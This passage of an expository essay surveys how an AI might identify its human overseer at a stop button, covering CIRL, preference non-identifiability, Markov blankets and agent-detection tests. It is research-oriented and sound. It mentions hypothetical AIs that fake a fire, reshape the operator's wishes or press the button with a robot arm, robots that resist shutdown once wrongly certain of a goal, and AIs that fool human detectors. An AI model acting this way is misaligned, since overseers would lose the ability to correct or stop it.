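The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, made this one of its official research problems. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls it ontology identification and explains it with diamonds. Suppose the goal is to have as much diamond as possible, and the designer has precisely defined diamond as an arrangement of atoms. The AI's world model is an arbitrary computer program that reproduces its observations, so someone still has to identify which patterns in the running program are atoms. The open questions are how to find the goal's ontology in a world model, and which kinds of world model make this possible. The paper gives no general answer. Diamond is also an easy case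 because chemists can define it in terms of atoms, while nobody has such a definition of Alice.

A related problem is how the AI locates itself in its model. A complete physical description of the factory would include the camera and the computer, but it would not identify which physical events are the image that the AI is now receiving. The AI needs a bridge rule like the one QACI uses to find its files, but this rule must link the physics in the model to an observer's inputs. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) illustrates this with an imaginary agent called Cai, which lives on one tile of a three-by-three grid. Each tile is black, white or gray. Cai never sees these shades directly and receives only a sequence of cyan, yellow and magenta, which it takes to come from the four neighboring tiles.

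Two hypotheses fit the sequence equally well. In the first, black always looks cyan, white looks yellow and gray looks magenta, but the laws by which tiles change have several exceptions. In the second, the only law is that neighboring gray and white tiles swap shades, but a gray tile to the north looks like a black one. The second hypothesis therefore has simpler physics than the first but a more complicated bridge. The two imply different things about the current state of the world and about what Cai will see next.

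An AI therefore has to weigh the simplicity of its bridges against the simplicity of its physics. If bridges could be arbitrarily complex, Bensinger notes, one could justify believing that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms are each linked separately to some complex experience. An AI that favored simple bridges too strongly would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations. Designers could hard-code the bridge and prevent the AI from doubting it, but they are not certain which bridge is correct, and the correct one may change when the AI's hardware does.

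A bridge can also link decisions to behavior, and the AI needs this kind for Alice. It would specify which physical events in the factory count as her deciding to stop the machinery. If the bridge is flexible enough, one could interpret the boiler's vibrations as her decisions. Cai can at least test its bridge against its own stream of colors, but the AI has access to Alice's decisions only through the behavior that the bridge is supposed to explain. Vanessa Kosoy's later bridge transform is meant to replace hand-written rules of this kind with a general mathematical construction.

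### A game with two players

Other researchers left these problems aside and asked how a robot could learn what a person wants once it knows who the person is. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches a person's behavior and infers the reward function behind it, meaning the rule that scores outcomes for that person. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, saw two flaws in using this method directly. First, a robot that watches people in the morning and adopts the desire it infers would want coffee for itself, when it should want its owner to have coffee. Second, the method assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching, but a person who wants help will often stop to explain or demonstrate.

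Their alternative, CIRL for short, is a cooperative game between a human, H, and a robot, R. Both receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it depends on. The formal definition has these components:

| Symbol | Meaning | In the factory |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | machinery running or stopped, smoke or no smoke |
| Aᴴ | the human's possible actions | press the button, or wait |
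| Aᴿ | the robot's possible actions | run the machinery faster, slower or not at all |
| T(s′ \| s, aᴴ, aᴿ) | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | how smoke spreads, what pressing the button does |
| Θ | the possible values of θ, a fixed parameter that describes what the human wants | how much Alice cares about output and about safety |
| R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) | the reward to both players | how well things are going by Alice's standards |
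| P₀(s, θ) | the probabilities at the start | what the robot believes about her on the first day |
| γ | a number from 0 to 1 that discounts later rewards | how much next week matters compared with today |

The game begins with a random starting state and a random value of θ, and the human learns θ. In each round, both players observe the state and choose their actions. Both then receive the reward and see what the other did, and the world moves to its next state. The best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about θ, which makes these games much easier to solve than cooperative games in general.

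An example from the paper shows why the human would teach. A woman and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ. She goes first and can make two items, then the robot can make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose that θ is 0.49 and that the robot starts out treating every value of θ as equally likely. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples and the robot assumes she chose as she would alone, it will estimate θ at 0.25 and make 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each and the robot takes this as a sign that she is nearly indifferent between them, it will make 50 of each, worth 50, so she gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

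### The human in the definition

The robot never has to look for the human in this game, because she is a player from the beginning and the designer supplies the list of her possible actions. In the office example, she can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each, and nothing else that happens in the room counts as her action. An earlier model by Alan Fern and colleagues had treated the human as part of the environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made her a separate player because only a player has a reason to teach, and this gave them their best results.

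Both "Which system is Alice?" and "Which of its effects are her decisions?" therefore have answers before the game starts. In case B, Alice falls onto the button. If the designer has defined "press" as electrical contact, her fall counts as one of her actions. A robot that assumes she presses exactly when she wants to stop will be certain that she wants to stop, even if the camera shows her tripping. With the numbers used earlier for the causal graph, it should have given that a probability of 0.10.

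The designer could instead define her action as the decision itself and make her hand, the floor and the button parts of the state. A fall would then be an accident in the world, and the robot could draw the right conclusion from it. However, under the rules the robot sees the human's action, so in this version it can observe her decision directly, which no real machine can do.

The definition excludes most of the other cases. Only the human's strategy selects her action in the game, so a robot arm can't select it for her, as it does in case C. Both players see the true state, which rules out the false fire of case D. θ never changes, so the AI can't reshape her as in case F. However, the impostor in case E becomes the human in the game if the designer's software reads his key presses as hers. None of this is a mistake in the theory, which is about learning and teaching. But a builder who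 applies it to a real factory has to decide how to handle these cases, and the proofs don't cover errors in those decisions.

Later versions of the theory keep these assumptions while relaxing others. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives a much faster method for solving the games, which also works when the human is not fully rational. *AssistanceZero* (2025) raised the number of possible reward parameters from about ten in earlier experiments to about 10⁴⁰⁰, but still takes one human and one assistant as given players. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), the human selects from a finite list of actions, again given as input.

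### Opposite wishes, same behavior

Solving the identification problem completely would let an AI know which system is Alice and recognize every decision she makes, but the AI would still have to work out what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) argue in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* that it could not do this from her behavior alone, even if it knew exactly what she would do in every situation.

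They split a person into two parts. The reward function R gives each action in each state a value between −1 and 1, and represents what she wants. The planner *p* turns a reward function into a policy π, a rule that says what she does in each state. All her skill, bias and confusion belong to the planner. The AI knows π and needs a pair for which

p(R) = π.

Say that Alice presses the button whenever smoke fills the hall. On one account, pressing is worth +1 to her and waiting −1, and her planner picks the action with the highest value. On another, pressing is worth −1 and waiting +1, and her planner picks the action with the lowest. Both predict that she presses. In general, for any planner *p* one can define an opposite planner −p by the rule (−p)(R) = p(−R). It follows that

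(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Alice might want the machinery to stop when there is smoke, or she might want it to keep running but always do the opposite of what she wants. Both accounts predict the same behavior from her in every case, so observing her further can't show which is right. An AI that adopts the second account will keep the machinery running because it concludes that this is what she wants.

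Any reward function fits her behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and returns π. An AI that can't tell R from −R therefore risks a large loss. Suppose that the best plan open to the AI scores 10 by R and the worst scores −6. A plan that scores *x* by R scores −*x* by −R, so it falls short of the best result by 10 − *x* under R and by 6 + *x* under −R. These shortfalls add up to 16, so at least one of them is 8 or more. If R is the reward function with the widest range, 16 is the greatest possible loss, so every plan risks losing at least half of it.

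### Why simplicity does not choose between them

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest hypothesis. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by description length. Adding two minus signs turns a program for (p, R) into one for (−p, −R), and vice versa, so their description lengths can differ by only a few bits. That difference depends on the programming language and gives no information about Alice.

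Some absurd pairs are short as well. One combines a reward function that is zero everywhere with a planner that returns π regardless of the reward. Under this pair, Alice has no preferences, so anything an AI does serves her equally well. Another gives her a reward of 1 for whatever she was going to do, which makes her perfectly rational and leaves the AI no way to improve on her choices. Describing either pair takes hardly any more bits than describing π. No pair that fits can be much shorter than π, because anyone who has the pair can calculate π from it, so the absurd pairs are always close to the minimum length.

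Mindermann and Armstrong believe that the sensible pair is well above it. It has to specify exactly how strong each of her biases is, such as how much an irrelevant number she has just seen changes what she will pay for chocolate. People from different cultures disagree about such judgments, and one person's judgments can change with the order of the questions. This suggests that the sensible pair contains information not in her behavior. Mindermann and Armstrong present this part as a conjecture, and critics have focused on it.

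The critics point out that a similar argument would apply to physics. Laws that do nothing fit any history of the universe if the initial conditions already contain that whole history, yet few physicists have given up on simplicity. A pair can also contain more information than the behavior without being longer than the shortest description of the behavior. If Alice's brain produces her actions by planning for what she wants, the shortest program for her behavior may compute it from the sensible pair, and the absurd pairs would be slightly longer.

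Defenders answer that one can predict Alice without splitting her into a planner and a reward function, but an AI that is supposed to serve her needs the split. It is also doubtful that a brain contains anything that corresponds to a single reward function. A couple of extra bits would rule out the absurd pairs listed so far, but others almost as absurd would remain, and a designer who excludes them one by one ends up specifying the answer by hand. The critics have a good case against the conjecture, but their objection does little to weaken the argument from the pair with reversed signs, which doesn't depend on the conjecture.

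Because of this result, the AI in practice needs assumptions about how people plan. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. They think that people share many of them, since people often agree about who is being irrational, and they hope that a small set will be enough. Owain Evans and colleagues, for example, simulated agents moving around a grid of restaurants, some of which strayed from their plans when they were near a donut shop. A program inferred the agents' preferences fairly well from their movements, but the program allowed for only six kinds of planner, none of them anti-rational.

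Behavioral research suggests that people do not discount future rewards at a constant rate. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, analyzed mathematical models of agents with this trait and showed that, even under some assumptions about how the agents plan, their behavior generally does not reveal enough about the reward function to determine the best policy.

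### Can an assistant correct its own mistakes?

Stuart Russell, one of the inventors of CIRL, has argued that the robot's uncertainty makes it safe. If it doesn't know what Alice wants, her reaching for the stop button is useful evidence about that, so it has a reason to let her press it. In an exchange reported in *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI replied that this reason lasts only while the robot can still learn something from her. If its rule for learning from people is wrong, it will settle on the wrong goal, expect no further useful evidence, and resist being switched off. It can also foresee this and start resisting earlier.

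Russell answered that a robot would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had initially given the true goal a probability of zero. With broad initial beliefs, it would ask permission and act cautiously. He added that a goal wrong by 0.1 percent might still serve people much better than they could serve themselves. Yudkowsky expected the error to be far larger under any rule anyone knows how to write down. He also said that nobody knows how to make a modern learning system pursue the real paperclips that cause a webcam image rather than the image itself.

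The article concludes that the dispute depends on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that nothing can correct. A wrong pointer is one way this could happen. Suppose the human in the game is defined as whoever sits at the console, and Bob sits down. A robot with very broad beliefs about θ will learn what Bob wants. It will be cautious, ask him questions and let him press the button. But it can't learn from the evidence that it should be serving Alice, because θ describes the player's wishes, not the player's identity.

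### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant trace such gaps to a habit in the theory of rational agents, which they illustrate with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so his inputs and outputs are clear, and he never has to think about himself as part of the game. AIXI is an agent like this. It treats its environment as something with a slot for the agent. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than it and made of the same material, and no screen or controller separates her from it. They call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded.

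Every real person is, like Emmy, part of the environment. On this account, theorists add the division between agent and environment when they describe the world, and it isn't part of the physics. Game theory similarly divides the world into players and everything else, which Demski and Garrabrant consider almost as bad as dualism. CIRL makes this division too, with the human and the robot as the players.

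Even the idea of an available action becomes unclear. If a world model contains all of Emmy, then what she does is one more fact about the world, and only one of her options ever happens. The same is true of Alice. Suppose the AI can predict with certainty that she will press the button. To find out what would happen if she waited, it might calculate

P(fire | she waits) = P(fire and she waits) / P(she waits) = 0 / 0,

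which has no value. An intervention on a causal graph avoids the division, but only if someone has already chosen a variable in the graph to be her decision.

Copies make the boundary itself uncertain. If two Emmys run the same program and have had the same experiences, it is unclear whether one of them should reason as though she controlled both. That depends on whether she counts the other as part of herself. Case E depends on a similar question, because the AI has to decide whether the copy's hand on the button counts as Alice's.

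Demski and Garrabrant also describe assistance from the helper's side by imagining a game of CIRL with a toddler. The toddler may be too irrational to count as pursuing anything, or may want something that makes sense only in the toddler's own picture of the world. With the right questions, the helper could make the toddler seem to want almost anything. A very capable AI might see Alice much the same way. The AI first has to find Alice, and Demski and Garrabrant list the reliable identification of humans as an open problem. A detector that is only good on average could lead back to wireheading, because the AI would have a reason to look for whatever fools the detector.

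Their argument does not show that all ways of dividing up the world are equally good. A line around Alice's body is plainly a better boundary than one that cuts through her elbow and includes half of the console, but *Embedded Agency* gives no rule that explains why.

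## Drawing a boundary by statistical independence (from 2013)

A statistical rule might explain why Alice's skin is a better boundary than a line through her elbow. The factory affects her brain mainly through her senses, and her brain affects the factory mainly through her muscles. If these were the only links between them, an AI that knew everything about her senses and muscles would learn nothing more about her brain from the rest of the factory. A set of variables that separates an inside from an outside in this way is called a Markov blanket.

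### What a Markov blanket is

Judea Pearl introduced the term "Markov blanket" in 1988. A variable's blanket is the smallest set of other variables that, once known, makes it independent of all the rest. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey, gives the usual method for finding the blanket in a causal graph, which is to take the variable's parents (those with arrows into it), its children, and its children's other parents.

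A small example needs only three bits. X is a fair coin toss outside, Y is a copy of X in the blanket, and Z is a copy of Y on the inside. Each copy is correct with probability 0.9. The inside bit matches the outside bit if both copies are right or both are wrong, so

P(Z = X) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

The coin toss starts with one bit of uncertainty, and knowing Z leaves 0.68 bits of it, so

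I(X; Z) = 1 − 0.68 = 0.32 bits.

Now suppose the AI sees that Y is 1. Then Z is 1 with probability 0.9, whether X was 1 or 0. Once Y is known, the outside and the inside share no information.

If a fresh coin toss overwrites Y after Z has copied it, the new value of Y carries no information about X or Z, which again share 0.32 bits. Only the old value separates them. For anything that changes, the blanket therefore has to be the history of the boundary rather than its state at one moment.

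In the factory's causal graph, the blanket of Alice's decision consists of her hand, which is the decision's child, and her stumble, which is the hand's other parent because it could have moved the hand instead. A blanket can therefore include things that nobody would call part of Alice's decision-making.

### Friston's claim about living things

The neuroscientist Karl Friston applied this statistical tool to living things. His free energy principle holds that they act as though they were minimizing free energy, a quantity that is high when a model of the world fits the sensory input badly. The principle requires a boundary between the organism and the world. Friston uses a Markov blanket for this, and divides it into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. For Alice, these would be something like her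 retinas and her muscles.

Friston's 2013 paper *Life as we know it* tried to show a Markov blanket forming by itself. Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues describe the simulation step by step in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*. Particles moved through a thick fluid and affected each other at short range through mechanical and electrochemical forces, but a third exerted no electrochemical force on the others. Once the particles had formed a blob, Friston drew an arrow from one particle to another wherever the first affected the second electrochemically. He took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside, then followed the arrows to find their blanket, which consists of their parents, children and children's other parents. The blanket particles surrounded the eight like a cell membrane.

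The picture is less impressive than it looks, because if particles affect only their neighbors, the blanket of a cluster will consist of its neighbors. Bruineberg and colleagues add that Friston fixed the size of the inside beforehand and gave no reason for leaving the mechanical forces out of the graph. They also quote later papers that make stronger claims. In one, Friston and a co-author wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket".

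### Biehl's entities in a Markov chain

Friston's method finds an inside at one moment but doesn't determine which inside at the next moment belongs to the same thing. Martin Biehl's thesis, *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2018), takes up this problem in a simpler kind of world, a Markov chain with several variables that all change in steps, where each new state depends only on the one before. The Game of Life, in which patterns called gliders move across a grid of cells, is one such world. Biehl points out that methods that identify patterns one step at a time usually fail when two gliders collide, because nothing determines whether a glider that emerges is one of the old ones. He sees the same problem in Friston's blankets, at least as Friston first formulated them.

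Biehl therefore looks for patterns that already extend through both space and time. His idea is that every part of an entity makes the other parts more probable, as half a living organism is much rarer than a whole one. For any way of cutting a pattern into parts, he calculates

log₂ [ P(whole pattern) / product of P(each part) ].

Suppose that a head and a torso each turn up in a certain place with probability 1/100, and both together with probability 1/200. The cut between them scores log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. It would score zero if they turned up independently. A pattern's overall score is the lowest score of any cut, and it must be positive for the pattern to count as an entity. Alice and an unrelated forklift don't count as a single entity because the cut between them scores zero, however high the cut between her head and torso scores. However, Alice and her console might count as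 one, since finding one makes finding the other more likely.

Biehl also defines actions and perceptions for entities. Roughly, an entity acts if another possible entity in the same surroundings would continue differently, so that the surroundings alone do not determine what happens. It perceives the differences in its surroundings that affect how it continues. This improves on drawing an outline, but it counts too much as action for the stop button. If Alice falls because of a weak ankle, and a version of her with a strong one would have stayed upright on the same floor, her fall seems to count as an action.

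Biehl starts from the view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, but he leaves goals out of the thesis. He notes that soap bubbles also satisfy his condition for an entity. He applied the definitions only to chains with two variables, and says that larger systems would need significant approximations. A pattern of ten cells already has 115,974 possible cuts, and the pattern for Alice would have many more cells.

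### Is the boundary in the world or in the model?

Bruineberg and colleagues, in a 2022 critique published in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* with commentaries and a response, accuse Friston and his followers of confusing a model with the thing it models. They distinguish a "Pearl blanket", a feature of a scientist's model that helps with calculations, from a "Friston blanket", which is supposed to be a real boundary of a real organism. Using Pearl blankets successfully doesn't support claims about Friston blankets, because those claims need further premises about how the model relates to the world.

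Their best example is the knee-jerk reflex. A doctor's hammer or a command from the patient's brain can trigger the spinal signals that contract a muscle and make the leg kick. Those signals are a child of both the hammer and the command, so the hammer is in the blanket of the command, although nobody thinks it is part of the patient. Starting from the spinal neurons instead has the same problem, because a stranger who kicks the leg would then enter the blanket.

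The stop button has the same structure, and adding variables to the factory's graph moves the blanket around:

| Variables in the model besides Alice's decision | Blanket of her decision |
|---|---|
| hand, button | hand |
| the same, and stumble | hand, stumble |
| the same, and robot arm | hand, stumble, robot arm |
| the same, and the nerve from her brain to her hand | nerve |
| the same, and an electrode on the nerve | nerve, electrode |

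The blanket first looks right in the fourth row, where it leaves out both the stumble and the robot arm. But it leaves them out only because somebody included the nerve, and the electrode brings an outside cause back in. Bruineberg and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Anderson's similar worry that if the boundary is whatever lies causally closest to the brain, it moves inward from the fingertip to the nearest synapse and then to the ions in it.

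The replies disagreed about how sharp the distinction is. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, criticized the division into two kinds of blanket. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, agreed that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about reality from a modeling tool, but saw a continuum between the two readings. Kiefer and Hohwy defended a realist view in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Friston's reply addressed three questions, of which the third, whether there is a privileged Markov blanket, matters most for finding Alice. Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) held to their position in *The Emperor Is Naked*, their response to the 35 commentaries, and ended it by criticizing the indiscriminate use of Markov blankets and the free energy principle.

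A designer can stay out of much of this dispute, because the AI has to divide only its own world model, which is a map anyway, and a useful division would be enough. But the blanket still depends on the choice of variables. *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) explicitly defines a variable's blanket relative to a chosen set of variables. If an AI replaces its model of staff members with a model of cells, it gets a new set of blankets, and the mathematics does not determine which of them corresponds to the old one around Alice.

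### Too many blankets

Another problem is that every group of variables in a graph has a Markov blanket, since all the other variables together would serve as one. A model with 20 variables has 1,048,574 groups that contain some of the variables but not all, and any of them could be the inside. Statistical independence alone therefore doesn't favor Alice's skin as the boundary. If the boundary ran through her elbow, the variables inside it would still have a blanket, which would include a slice of bone, muscle and nerve.

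Standard algorithms for finding blankets avoid the difficulty because the user names a target variable. The algorithm then uses tests of conditional independence to find the variables that shield the target from the rest. *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) compares four of these algorithms. TC keeps a variable if the target still depends on it once all the others are known. The other three build the blanket up gradually. The best known of them, IAMB, first adds variables associated with the target and then removes those that turn out to be unnecessary. All four performed about equally well.

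Newer algorithms still start from a target. *Integrating Background Knowledge for Scalable Causal Discovery* (2026) saves tests by starting the search from variables already known to belong to the blanket. *High-Order Markov Blanket Discovery via a k-Order Relaxation of the Faithfulness Assumption* (2026) weakens the common assumption that the independences in the data match the graph. Suppose the machinery stops if exactly one of two keys is turned, and each key is turned half the time. Knowing whether one key is turned then gives the AI no information about whether the machinery stops, although knowing both is enough to determine it, so a search that tests variables one at a time could miss the keys. The larger obstacle in Alice's case is that her decision is a latent variable. The AI has no measurements of it to give such an algorithm, and would have little need for the blanket if it did.

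### Beck and Ramstead's search for objects

In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) search for the objects themselves, without a target. Ramstead also wrote a reply to Bruineberg, and here he and Beck concede a good deal to the critics. They say that a blanket shows only one possible way to partition a system, and that choosing among the many blankets requires an additional principle.

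Earlier work by Friston and others mostly identified objects by their stability, requiring that the parts of the object and its blanket stay the same. Beck and Ramstead object that this rules out a flame moving along a fuse, because the flame keeps burning new material, but counts any arbitrary stretch of the fuse as an object. They instead choose the division into objects that gives the simplest description of how the whole system behaves. This principle would probably rule out the line through Alice's elbow, because her forearm moves with the rest of her and a description that separated them would need extra detail to account for that.

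Their model has three groups of hidden variables, *s* for the environment, *b* for the boundary and *z* for the inside. These change according to

ds/dt = f_s(s, b) + noise

db/dt = f_b(s, b, z) + noise

dz/dt = f_z(b, z) + noise.

The inside and the environment do not appear in each other's equations, so they can affect each other only through the boundary. The data are measurements of many small elements, such as the balls of a toy or points along a fuse. At each moment, a label marks each element as part of the environment, the boundary or the inside, and the element's measurements depend only on the hidden variables of that group. Labels can change over time, but an element cannot go from the inside to the environment without passing through the boundary.

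The program alternates between estimating the labels, the hidden variables and the rules of change until they settle. To make this feasible, Beck and Ramstead assume that the hidden variables follow linear rules. They ran the program at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, a measure that rewards fitting the data and penalizes complicated explanations. They tried four simulated systems:

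| System | What the program labelled as an object |
|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, five hanging balls that knock into each other | most often, whichever balls are swinging, on either side |
| A burning fuse | the flame, with a boundary in front of it and another behind it |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that circles chaotically around two centers | the point while it is near the left center; near the right one, it counts as environment |
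| Particle Lenia, a soup of particles that forms something like a cell | five objects, including a nucleus and a membrane at different stages |

The fuse test gave the most convincing result. The program handled the flame's moving boundary, a kind of case critics had often raised against Friston, and it stopped labelling anything as an object when the flame went out. In the Newton's cradle test, an older method with fixed blankets found only one object, centered on the middle ball, however many balls were swinging.

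Other results show how much freedom remains in where to draw the boundary. In its second most common solution for the cradle, the program labelled the still balls as the boundary, a ball swinging on one side as the object, and a ball swinging on the other side as the environment. Some runs on the fuse labelled the burnt part as the object, though they scored worse. In the cell simulation, Beck and Ramstead allowed for eleven objects and the program used five. Eight particles between the nucleus and the membrane kept switching between objects.

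Beck and Ramstead judge the labels mainly by whether they look sensible to people, which is hard to avoid when no correct answer exists. They say this version cannot be relied on for prediction. It treats everything nonlinear as noise, and without new data its labels soon become equally likely. They also say the labels have no metaphysical significance and are useful for prediction and compression. In a 2019 paper that Bruineberg and colleagues quote, Ramstead and others had called their own claims about the boundaries of cognitive systems "ontological".

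One successor from 2026 comes from product design. Possati (2026), in *Design, Cups, and Blankets*, objects that Beck and Ramstead's program finds whatever surface the data favor, while a designer wants a surface that does a job. He adds requirements to the score. Each has a target τ, a tolerance ε and a weight *w*, and if the model predicts a value φ for the boundary, the penalty depends on

w × max(0, |φ − τ| − ε).

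If the wall of a cup should be at 30 degrees, give or take 2, a boundary with a predicted temperature of 37 degrees is 5 degrees outside the range, so its violation is 5*w*. In Possati's simulations, the requirements dominated the result when the data were weak, and he shows mathematically that they determine it entirely when the data are completely uninformative. An AI designer could add requirements that describe Alice. But if the data don't distinguish her from Bob, the requirements alone determine which of them the AI identifies, so the designer has to get them right.

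### The boundary at the stop button

Nobody has tried these programs on people in a factory, but the published results suggest that the AI might well find several bodies, along with forklifts and a boiler. It would label them object 1, object 2 and so on, and someone would still have to say which one is Alice.

In cases A and B, Alice's hand crosses the same boundary and pushes down the same button. Active states include every effect her inside has on the outside, so they don't distinguish a deliberate press from the weight of a falling body or the warmth of her breath on the console. In case C, the program might get her body wrong, because it always gave the same label to balls that moved together in Newton's cradle, and a robot arm that grips Alice's hand moves together with it. In case D, the deceptive fire enters through her senses as a real fire would, and her response leaves through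 her muscles, so the blanket doesn't show whether the fire was real.

Case E shows a deeper mismatch. Beck and Ramstead define an object's type by the statistics of its boundary over time, regardless of what is inside. An exact copy of Alice is therefore the same type of object as Alice, and so is an impostor who behaves exactly as she does. Labels that follow each body through time could distinguish two visible Alices. But the program can follow a flame through fresh fuel, and in Newton's cradle its object passes from the ball on the left to the ball on the right. The same flexibility could let it follow a job from one worker to the next. If Alice goes home and Bob takes over the console, the simplest description of the factory may contain one lasting object, "the operator".

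In Case F, Alice might or might not get a new label. When the simulated membrane grew rotating arms, the program gave it a new label, so a large enough change in Alice's behavior might turn her into a new object. If the AI changed only her opinions about the machinery, and she walked, typed and drank coffee as before, her label would probably stay the same. Either way, the label doesn't depend on whether the AI caused the change.

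Even the outline of Alice's body is only an approximate boundary, because heat and vibration pass through it everywhere and she moves around. Andrew Critch and others have since tried to measure such leaks and account for moving bodies.

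## Telling decisions from other causes by intervention (from 2018)

An outline of Alice's body is not enough to distinguish a press from a fall, because the difference is why her hand moved. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people use physics to predict how a stone will fall, but predict what an animal will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted on them sensibly. He called the second strategy the intentional stance. Since 2018, researchers have turned it into several tests that a machine could run, at least in principle.

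### A goal or a mechanism

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats the two strategies as rival hypotheses about a system that receives inputs *x* and returns outputs *y*. The natural description of a device is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while that of an agent is a goal it tries to achieve. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "start heating when the room is too cold" is about as simple as "keep the room near the right temperature". The network that picks moves for the Go program AlphaGo is much simpler to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win" takes four words and the device description is a vast list of numbers.

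Each hypothesis covers many possibilities, so each gets a weighted average:

M_device(y | x) = Σ w_d · P(y | x, device *d*)

M_agent(y | x) = Σ w_u · P(y | x, agent with goal *u*).

The agents are not perfect. Each takes one of the best actions for its goal with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the calculation averages over values of ε from 0 to 1. If both hypotheses start with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

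P(agent | x, y) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device).

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. An agent could have one of four goals, each to reach a different balloon. A device's next move depended on its last move and whatever was directly in front of it, which allows over 10¹⁴ fixed rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each hypothesis assigned to the movements, so a lower number means a better fit.

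| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| followed the walls | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| headed for the magenta balloon, then changed to the green one | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

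The gap of 6.85 in the second row means odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. In the fifth row, the agent hypothesis scored better than the alternative only with an extra allowance for agents that change their minds. Without that allowance, it scored 92.14.

These results depend on which goals and devices are on the two lists. The list of goals did not include "stay close to the walls", so the wall-follower was unlikely to be classified as an agent. If the list of devices contains every possible program, it includes programs that plan, and describing an agent as a device then takes only a fixed number of extra bits. An AI with a complete model of Alice's brain could describe her almost as well as a device as it could as an agent. The planner–reward ambiguity also returns because, with two available actions, a goal pursued with ε = 0.05 predicts the same behavior as the opposite goal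 with ε = 0.95. Vanessa Kosoy later proposed her own measure of how strongly a program pursues a utility function.

The method can help with case B. The hand falls along the path that gravity gives it, so if the AI treats that movement as a separate trajectory, it should look like a device's. In case C, however, the hand travels straight to the button, which looks like an agent's behavior even though the goal may belong to whoever controls the robot arm. Orseau and colleagues assume that someone has already identified the system and its inputs and outputs.

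### Movements that start inside

Another way to tell a press from a fall is to ask whether the movement started inside the person. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied this question in simulated creatures called animats, which slide left or right to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. An animat's brain has at most eight nodes, each on or off: two sensors, two motors, and four hidden nodes between them.

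The animats evolved under three conditions. In the easiest, they had two sensors and had to catch blocks of width 1 and avoid blocks of width 3. In the second, they had the same task but only one sensor. In the third, they had two sensors but had to catch blocks of widths 1 and 4 and avoid blocks of widths 2 and 3. Juel and colleagues evolved 50 populations over 30,000 generations for each condition.

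To find the causes of an action, they used a measure that Larissa Albantakis and others had developed for networks of this kind. It considers every set of sensors and hidden nodes one step before the action. For each set, it compares how probable the motor's state makes that set's earlier state with how probable it would be if one cut some of the connections between them:

α = minimum over cuts of log₂ [ P(earlier state | motor state) / P_cut(earlier state | motor state) ].

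The set with the highest α is the cause. In one example, a sensor and a hidden node together caused a motor to stay off, with a strength of 1.415 bits (a ratio of about 2.7). The analysis then repeats for those causes, and so on for up to 15 steps.

Hidden nodes caused a larger share of the actions of animats with one sensor, presumably because these animats had to remember what a second sensor would have shown. This result covers only the successful animats, and only 11 of the 50 one-sensor populations reached a success rate of 80 percent. The animats with two sensors and the harder task showed no such shift, but the chains of causes were longer and stronger in both difficult conditions than in the easy one. The same animat could also make the same move at different times because of different causes, and a sensor connected directly to a motor was sometimes not a cause of what the motor did.

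The method suits the stop button because it examines one action at a time, and the AI needs to know about this press rather than Alice's presses in general. But "an action that starts inside the agent" is a poor definition of a decision. A convulsion starts in the brain but isn't a decision, and a deliberate press in response to smoke is a decision even though it depends heavily on the eyes and nose. The calculation also requires the probability of every transition between brain states, which is feasible for the animat's eight nodes but not for Alice's brain. Juel and colleagues add that they chose the animat's nodes beforehand, and that a fuller account of agency would need a way to find which nodes make up the agent.

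### Adapting to what actions do

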